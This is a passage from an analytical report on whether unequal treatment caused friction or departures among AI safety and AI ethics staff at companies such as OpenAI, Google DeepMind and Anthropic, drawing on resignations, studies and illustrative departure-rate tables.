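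In Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, the main conflict inside OpenAI was apparently between a Safety "clan" and an Applied one, which wanted to get the technology into use, rather than between safety and ethics staff. This description of the clans comes from Mal Warwick on Books, a reader's review and so a weak source, but it fits Leike's complaint about products. OpenAI also had so few ethics staff that safety staff hardly had a second group to quarrel with. According to The Nation (2025), Hao drew on company memos and internal messages as well as interviews, and OpenAI withdrew an invitation for her to interview employees at its headquarters.

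The small number of complaints about colleagues is only weak evidence that the groups got on well. AI research is a small field, and someone who publicly criticises a former colleague may need a job from that person later. Criticising a chief executive is also risky, but reporters are much more likely to ask about chief executives than about colleagues.

### What relative deprivation predicts

Relative deprivation is the sense of being unfairly worse off than a group one compares oneself with. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues used the idea to explain why American airmen in the Second World War were less satisfied with their chances of promotion than military policemen, although airmen were promoted far more often. An airman still waiting for promotion had seen many friends promoted before him, while a military policeman had seen few.

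Ethics staff will feel deprived relative to frontier safety staff only if they compare themselves with that group, believe they are worse off, and think the difference is unfair. An ethicist who compares her team with product engineers, or its budget with what it was two years ago, may be just as unhappy without resenting the safety team. She may also accept that safety researchers need more chips, and so not think the difference is unfair.

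Frontier safety staff can feel deprived too, because that feeling can depend more on what people expected than on how much they have. OpenAI's Superalignment team almost certainly had more compute than any ethics team, but its members compared what they got with what the company had promised.

If unequal treatment caused friction between safety and ethics staff, relations should be worst where the two groups work closely together, know what each other receives, and see a large gap. Google would be a better place to look for this than Twitter, which seems to have had an ethics team but no frontier safety team.

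### An experiment with colleagues' salaries

*Inequality at Work* (Card, Mas and colleagues, 2012) tested how people react to learning what their colleagues earn. In 2008 the Sacramento Bee newspaper put the pay of California's public employees on a searchable website. The economists emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses to tell them about the site. A few days later they surveyed all employees at the three campuses about their pay, their job and whether they planned to look for another one.

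The theory behind the experiment can be written as a short formula:

S = u(w) + v(w − m)

Here S is a worker's satisfaction, w is her pay and m is the pay of the colleagues she compares herself with. The term u is what her own pay is worth to her, and v is how she feels about the difference between w and m. Suppose she earns $60,000 and assumes her colleagues do too, so the difference is zero. If she learns that they earn $70,000, the difference becomes −$10,000 and she is less satisfied, although her pay has not changed. But she might also take it as good news, because it suggests that she could earn $70,000 one day.

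Nearly 50% of the people who received the email used the website, compared with 19% of the others. Among those paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. It also raised the share who were both dissatisfied and very likely to look for a new job by 5.2 percentage points, from roughly 13% to 18%. People paid above the median did not become significantly more satisfied. The effects were strongest in the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and a person's pay rank mattered more than the gap in dollars.

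These figures are averages for everyone who received the email, including people who never opened the website, so the effect on those who looked was probably larger. The main weakness is that only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and people who received the email were slightly less likely to answer. To check whether this distorted the results, Card and colleagues sent some employees a similar email about a site that listed only top administrators' pay. That email reduced the response rate about as much but had no clear effect on satisfaction. Two to three years later, the lowest-paid quarter of those told about the newspaper's site may have left at a slightly higher rate, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure.

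The experiment makes it plausible that ethics researchers would be less happy at work if they learned that safety colleagues earned more. Its findings are harder to apply to the known differences between the groups, which are mostly in headcount, compute and influence. The only close comparison of pay is between two Anthropic jobs that advertised the same range.

It is also uncertain which colleagues people compare themselves with. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of those who visited the site because of the email looked up colleagues in their own department, and 54% looked up another department. Low-paid administrative and support staff reacted more strongly to their rank within the department than across the campus, while campus-wide rank seemed to matter more to professors. AI researchers may resemble professors in this respect because they publish and move between teams, so an ethicist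 might well compare herself with a safety researcher in another department.

Card and colleagues did not measure hostility towards better-paid coworkers or willingness to work with them. An underpaid employee could blame the head of department and still enjoy working with a better-paid coworker.

### Research done together

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), by 13 Google DeepMind researchers, proposed testing AI systems at three levels. These are what the system can do, which is the main subject of existing safety tests; what happens when people use it; and how it affects society. For false medical advice, a tester might first ask whether a chatbot gives it, then whether users believe it, and finally whether it makes people in general trust doctors less. The framework included both the usual safety tests and the questions ethics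 staff tend to ask.

Frontier safety staff were directly involved in a second project. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's work on risks ranging from child safety and stereotypes to help with biological weapons. Its 19 authors included Sebastian Farquhar of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. The paper acknowledges that public debate sometimes treats safety and ethics as separate, but says that collaboration between research groups had been of "great value" and that much the same methods worked for both. This is the clearest published statement by frontier safety staff about working with ethics colleagues, but it comes from an official company report, where authors would be unlikely to complain about each other.

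Google DeepMind's two review councils could request research, so they set some of the questions that researchers studied. When reviews of early models that handled images as well as text revealed a need for better tests of discrimination, researchers developed new ones. An ethics problem thus led to new work through an official process, without anyone having to persuade a product manager. The company's priorities also reflected its voluntary commitments to the White House.

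The teams needed access to models and engineers. Developers could run some tests repeatedly during training, while safety and responsibility teams kept other tests at "arm's length", using questions the developers had not seen. The authors do not break down compute or staff time by group, so it is unclear whether the two groups contributed or received equal resources.

Ethics researchers got prominent credit. Laura Weidinger was one of three lead authors, and William Isaac, who had also worked on the 2023 framework, was one of two senior authors. An author list is only rough evidence of who did the work, but there is no sign in this one that safety staff took over the project and its credit.

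The joint report came out in April 2024, three months after Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team, so unequal treatment elsewhere in the company didn't prevent cooperation inside Google DeepMind. But ethics researchers there were close to the models and had senior support, so they may have had less to resent than colleagues in other divisions.

In October 2024, Anthropic published an experiment on social bias that members of its Societal Impacts and interpretability teams had run together. They adjusted features inside a model, which are patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts, to see whether its answers would become less biased. Moderate adjustments could change the answers without much loss of ability, but an adjustment aimed at one kind of bias sometimes affected another. The question came from ethics research, and the features came from earlier interpretability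 work. Esin Durmus, a member of Societal Impacts, was the first author. The ethics researchers could hardly have run the experiment without their colleagues' tools, which had taken specialised skills and a lot of computing power to develop.

Safety research can also help ethics staff even when the two groups have no joint project. According to Fortune, researchers working on AGI safety have developed methods that keep chatbots from using racist or toxic language.

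### Inequality, old disagreements or shared deadlines?

Disagreements about which risks matter best explain the public quarrel. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify how safety and ethics papers treated each other's field, and checked part of its work by hand. About 95% of the papers did not engage with the other field in any depth. Only 32 rejected its approach outright, about 26 of them from ethics and six from safety. Some ethics papers argued, for example, that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that existing systems often lack. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also describes a structural divide between the fields, but argues that closer collaboration is feasible.

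Relative deprivation could also explain why most of the attacks came from ethics researchers, since the less favoured group has more to complain about. But these papers came mostly from outside the companies, so they are weak evidence about relations between colleagues. The two explanations also overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide partly as a struggle over attention and funding, and anyone who thinks a risk is exaggerated will probably think the people studying it get too much money.

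Inside companies, pressure to launch products explains more of the first-hand complaints. Ali and colleagues heard that some product teams worried about launch dates and became defensive or dismissed ethics as someone else's problem. Leike also complained that OpenAI put products first. This pressure could give the two groups a common cause, as Krueger hoped, or make them compete for the remaining time and chips.

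The evidence that inequality itself caused friction is mostly indirect. Some members of Google's responsibility team asked unsuccessfully to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind. They evidently thought those teams were better placed, but people don't usually ask to join colleagues they resent. Inequality could still have made existing disagreements more bitter. Surveying both groups at one company about whom they compared themselves with and whom they blamed would be a much better test.

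Unequal treatment can also weaken cooperation without causing resentment. For example, a safety researcher who wants to know whether people would follow a chatbot's dangerous instructions needs a colleague who studies users. If the company has cut that colleague's job, the two can't work together, even if they got on well.

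## Who left, and did unequal treatment drive them out?

Frontier safety staff and ethics staff have both left AI companies unhappy since 2022, but none of the best-known resignation statements includes a complaint that the other group got better treatment. Frontier safety staff who explained their resignations mostly objected to their employer's priorities or customers. Fewer ethics staff have published their reasons, partly because several of their teams ended in layoffs or transfers.

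### What counts as leaving?

Press lists tend to mix different kinds of departures. In February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) reported in one item that Zoë Hitzig had resigned from OpenAI over advertising and that two co-founders had left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted friendly farewells, though Musk implied that he had decided they should go.

Safety and ethics staff can be dismissed or laid off as a whole team, or they can resign in protest, take a better job, or move to another team in the same company. A protest resignation is the best evidence of what someone thought of their employer. A transfer doesn't reduce the company's headcount, but it can still empty a team.

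Departures often have mixed motives. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) announced that he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic to continue his research on attacks against AI models. He also wrote that a lot had changed since he joined Google, most importantly the merger of Brain into DeepMind.

Many people who didn't work on safety or ethics were leaving too. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to employees, rivals were poaching staff and engineers wanted shares in those companies before they went public. Google said that people in the industry regularly moved between companies. A safety researcher who left Google that summer could have had the same motives.

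### The fall from 30 to 16 at OpenAI

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, gave the best-known estimate of safety departures. He said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named ten others who had left, including Jan Leike and the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman.

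Ten named departures make a large fall credible, and OpenAI's published reply did not dispute the numbers. The exact figures are less certain because Kokotajlo had been gone for four months and presumably relied on friends who still worked there. He also said some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. If he didn't count them among the 16, fewer than 14 people left the company.

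Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up". He could not speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. Schulman, by contrast, wrote that he was joining Anthropic to focus on alignment, and not because OpenAI had failed to support that research.

Kokotajlo also told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He linked this to Sam Altman's return in November 2023 and the removal of three safety-minded board members. He did not compare safety staff with ethics staff.

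### Leike, Sharma and Turner in their own words

Leike resigned in May 2024 and explained why in a series of posts on X. According to CNN (2024), he complained about compute and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. He is the clearest case of someone resigning partly over resources, but he was comparing safety with products.

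Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. Hawley (2026), in *A 'World in Peril'*, called his letter a stark warning. The full text, which he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, is warmer and vaguer. He thanked his colleagues and said he had achieved what he wanted, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

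Sharma gave no example of these pressures, and confidentiality agreements kept him from sharing the internal documents in which he had discussed them. He planned to write and perhaps study poetry. His letter therefore reads partly as a protest and partly as a career change. In it he does not mention pay, compute or ethics staff. His last project, on how AI assistants could "distort our humanity", was close to ethics work.

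Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gives a much more specific reason. He resigned in June 2026, after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. He had spent months trying to get binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. His 25-page proposal would have created a review body, staffed by the chief scientist, to advise on contracts. If managers overrode its advice, the company's AI employees would learn of it in a yearly report. To make the proposal easier to accept, he gave the cloud division two of the body's seven seats and capped delays at ten days.

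Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says they never gave him an assessment. Google signed the deal in April, and Turner felt he could not stay "in good conscience". He says Hassabis defended such contracts by arguing that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would win out.

Turner did not resign for a better offer, since he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and had no job when he wrote the essay. But he thought he would have stayed only a few more months if Google had refused the deal, so the deal may have affected when he left more than whether he left. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, according to Nolan, yet Turner knew of only one other person who had left over it, a director of Android security, so counting resignations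 can evidently leave out most of the discontent in a company.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention, and his post on X got over 115 million views. He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep). Giving up those shares makes his concern more credible, although he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios calls him a researcher but doesn't name his team, so it is unclear whether he belonged to either group.

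### Ethics staff who resigned

First-hand explanations from ethics staff who chose to leave are scarce. MIT Technology Review's *How to survive as an AI ethicist* noted that Alex Hanna left Google's Ethical AI team in early 2022 for the research institute Timnit Gebru had founded. In a public farewell, Hanna criticised racism at Google and its treatment of people who complained. Hanna left months before ChatGPT came out and frontier safety teams began to grow quickly, so those teams are unlikely to have caused the departure.

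Dave, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, resigned from an earlier job partly because he lacked protection for raising objections. Other departures are harder to interpret, since neither Sara Tangdall at Google nor Chloé Bakalar at OpenAI seems to have publicly given a reason.

People who lost their jobs have said more, but they can only give their view of their employer's motives. Rumman Chowdhury said her team at Twitter had been "rightfully worried" about the change of leadership, according to the Berkman Klein Center. She lost her job too soon after the change for anyone to know whether she would have resigned.

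### Why Zoë Hitzig fits neither group neatly

Hitzig resigned the week OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained why in a New York Times essay, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and she feared that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, since AI is expensive to run.

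OpenAI had promised to label advertisements clearly and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these rules but doubted that later ones would, because the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override its principles. She compared this to Facebook's broken promises about privacy. Among other remedies, she suggested a board with binding authority over which conversations OpenAI could use for targeted advertising.

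A broad definition of ethics staff would include Hitzig, since manipulation of users is a typical concern of that group. But she had also worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, and had guided early safety policies. City AM presented her exit as one of a series of departures by safety researchers. Few ethics staff have publicly explained a resignation, so moving her from one group to the other would noticeably change any tally. Her essay does not complain about how OpenAI treated either group.

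### Burnout

Ethics staff described burnout before most of the cuts to their teams. Heikkilä's *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (2022) reported that Margaret Mitchell began having regular breakdowns while she worked at Google and took medical leave because of stress. Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, said burnout was becoming more common in responsible AI teams. Chowdhury, who was still at Twitter, had "burned out really hard at one point", according to IAPP's *Burnout high among responsible AI teams* (2022). Some employers offered extra pay and mental health support.

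Neither Mitchell nor Chowdhury left by choice, so their accounts are good evidence that the work was exhausting, but not that exhaustion made people quit.

Later studies help explain the strain. Deng and colleagues cite six studies in which people had to work beyond their formal jobs to make up for a shortage of staff, and this extra work contributed to burnout. Malone-Gawu interviewed nine AI practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), and they often had to justify fairness work when it competed with deadlines and budgets. The sample is small, and not everyone in it specialised in ethics.

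Some people give up ethics work without leaving their employer, so a count of resignations would miss them. In *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), five practitioners described the burden of leading responsible AI work, and colleagues sometimes did not recognise this work as part of their job. Two said that juggling it with their main role had pushed them to drop it altogether.

Frontier safety staff can burn out too. Testers who try to make a model give dangerous answers have to play the attacker and imagine the victims, and there is always another harm to test for. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this can demoralise them and cause compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy caused by their work. The argument applies equally to ethics staff who test for abuse. Long hours also affect people outside both groups. A Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for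 a long time. Blaming burnout in either group on how that group was treated would require knowing how much worse the burnout was there than in the rest of the company.

### The stated reasons compared

The table covers people who left by choice, plus the two practitioners who dropped their ethics duties. One person can appear in several rows.

| Reason | Frontier safety staff | Ethics staff | Others |
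|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of resources | Leike | – | – |
| Lack of authority or protection | Kokotajlo, Turner | Dave | – |
| Disagreement over products, priorities or military work | Leike, Kokotajlo, Turner | – | Hitzig, Coxon |
| Exhaustion | – | – | Two practitioners who dropped ethics duties |
| Better offers or other plans | Schulman, Sharma | – | Carlini |
| Racism and treatment of complaints | – | Hanna | – |
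| Better treatment of the other group | – | – | – |

The empty last row is fairly strong evidence that unequal treatment was not the main reason for the best-known resignations. Leike and Turner were willing to criticise powerful employers by name, so tact alone probably did not stop them from mentioning unequal treatment. The row is much weaker evidence about ethics staff, because it is based on two people, one of whom left before frontier safety teams began to grow quickly.

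Unequal treatment could also drive out staff who never mention it. If a company gives new posts to its safety team and leaves three ethicists to do the work of six, one of the ethicists may resign from exhaustion without ever thinking about the safety team. Departure rates might reveal this effect even though resignation letters can't.

### How to compare departure rates

A company's frontier safety team may be larger than its ethics team, so a fair comparison needs each team's yearly departure rate. This is the number of people who left during the year divided by the average number on the team. The comparison also needs the rate for similar staff elsewhere in the same company.

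| | Frontier safety team | Ethics team |
|---|---|---|
| Average headcount | 60 | 10 |
| Departures in a year | 12 | 4 |
| Departure rate | 20% | 40% |
| Rate for similar staff elsewhere in the company | 18% | 30% |
| Difference | 2 points | 10 points |

In an invented example, a reporter who counted departures at a company would find three times as many from the safety team as from the ethics team, although ethics workers were twice as likely to leave. Much of that gap arises because social scientists and policy specialists throughout the company leave more often than engineers do. The ethics team's 40% departure rate is only ten percentage points higher than the rate for similar staff.

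It also matters whether people resigned or were laid off. If the company laid off three of the four ethicists who left, and all 12 departing safety staff resigned, the resignation rate was 10% for ethics and 20% for safety, even though the ethics team lost a larger share of its people overall. Layoffs may have similarly reduced resignations among ethics staff across the industry after 2022, since people who have been laid off can no longer resign in protest.

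Judging departure rates on small teams also requires several years of data. If each member of a ten-person team has a 20% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, the team will lose four or more people in about one year in eight. But colleagues often leave together, which makes such a year more likely. OpenAI reportedly had one dedicated ethicist in 2026, so a single exit meant a 100% departure rate.

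The departure rate also depends on who counts as a member of the team. *Minimum Viable Ethics* notes that contractors and volunteers do a significant part of the work on small, new ethics teams. If a company ended the contracts of four contractors and kept its two employees, its departure rate would be zero if it counted only employees. Transfers need a separate count because they weaken the team without reducing the company's headcount. The team should also be compared with staff who joined at about the same time, since people may wait for their shares to vest before they leave.

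Kokotajlo's figures imply that OpenAI's AGI safety group lost nearly half its members in well under a year. That looks high even for a competitive industry, but there seems to be no public departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers over the same months. OpenAI could calculate one from its personnel records, which should also show who resigned, who lost their job and who changed teams.
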